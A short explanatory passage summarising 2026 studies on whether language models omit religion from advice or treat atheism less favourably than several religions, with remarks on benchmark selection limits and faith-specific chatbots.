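In *Omissive Bias in Religious Representation*, Wingate, Carty and colleagues (2026) gave 27 models 150 questions on matters such as grief, forgiveness and honesty to see whether their answers left out religion. An answer got full marks if it mentioned any religion, religious leader or religious practice, even meditation. The models mentioned religion less often than people expect, judging by a survey of 1,125 Americans. They mentioned it more often in answers to abstract questions about death or meaning than to practical ones about marriage, addiction or family conflict.

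The size of this gap is hard to interpret because the researchers started with 343 questions and kept the 150 on which models and people differed most. The benchmark therefore can't measure how often models generally omit religion. The contrast between abstract and practical questions is more informative, although the selection could have affected that too.

Across the two studies, models often left religion out of practical advice, but when users raised it, the models responded less favourably to atheism than to several religions. An auditor who ran only one of these tests could have reported a secular or a religious lean, depending on the test.

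Faith-specific chatbots are one response. *Is AI really neutral about religion?* (Brown, 2026) describes one built on Shia Islamic sources and meant to show where scholars disagree. Brown points out that its makers still have to decide which sources and authorities count. More simply, when a widow asks how to cope with her husband's death, a general chatbot could ask whether she belongs to a religious community, and suggest prayer or a talk with her priest only if she says faith matters to her.
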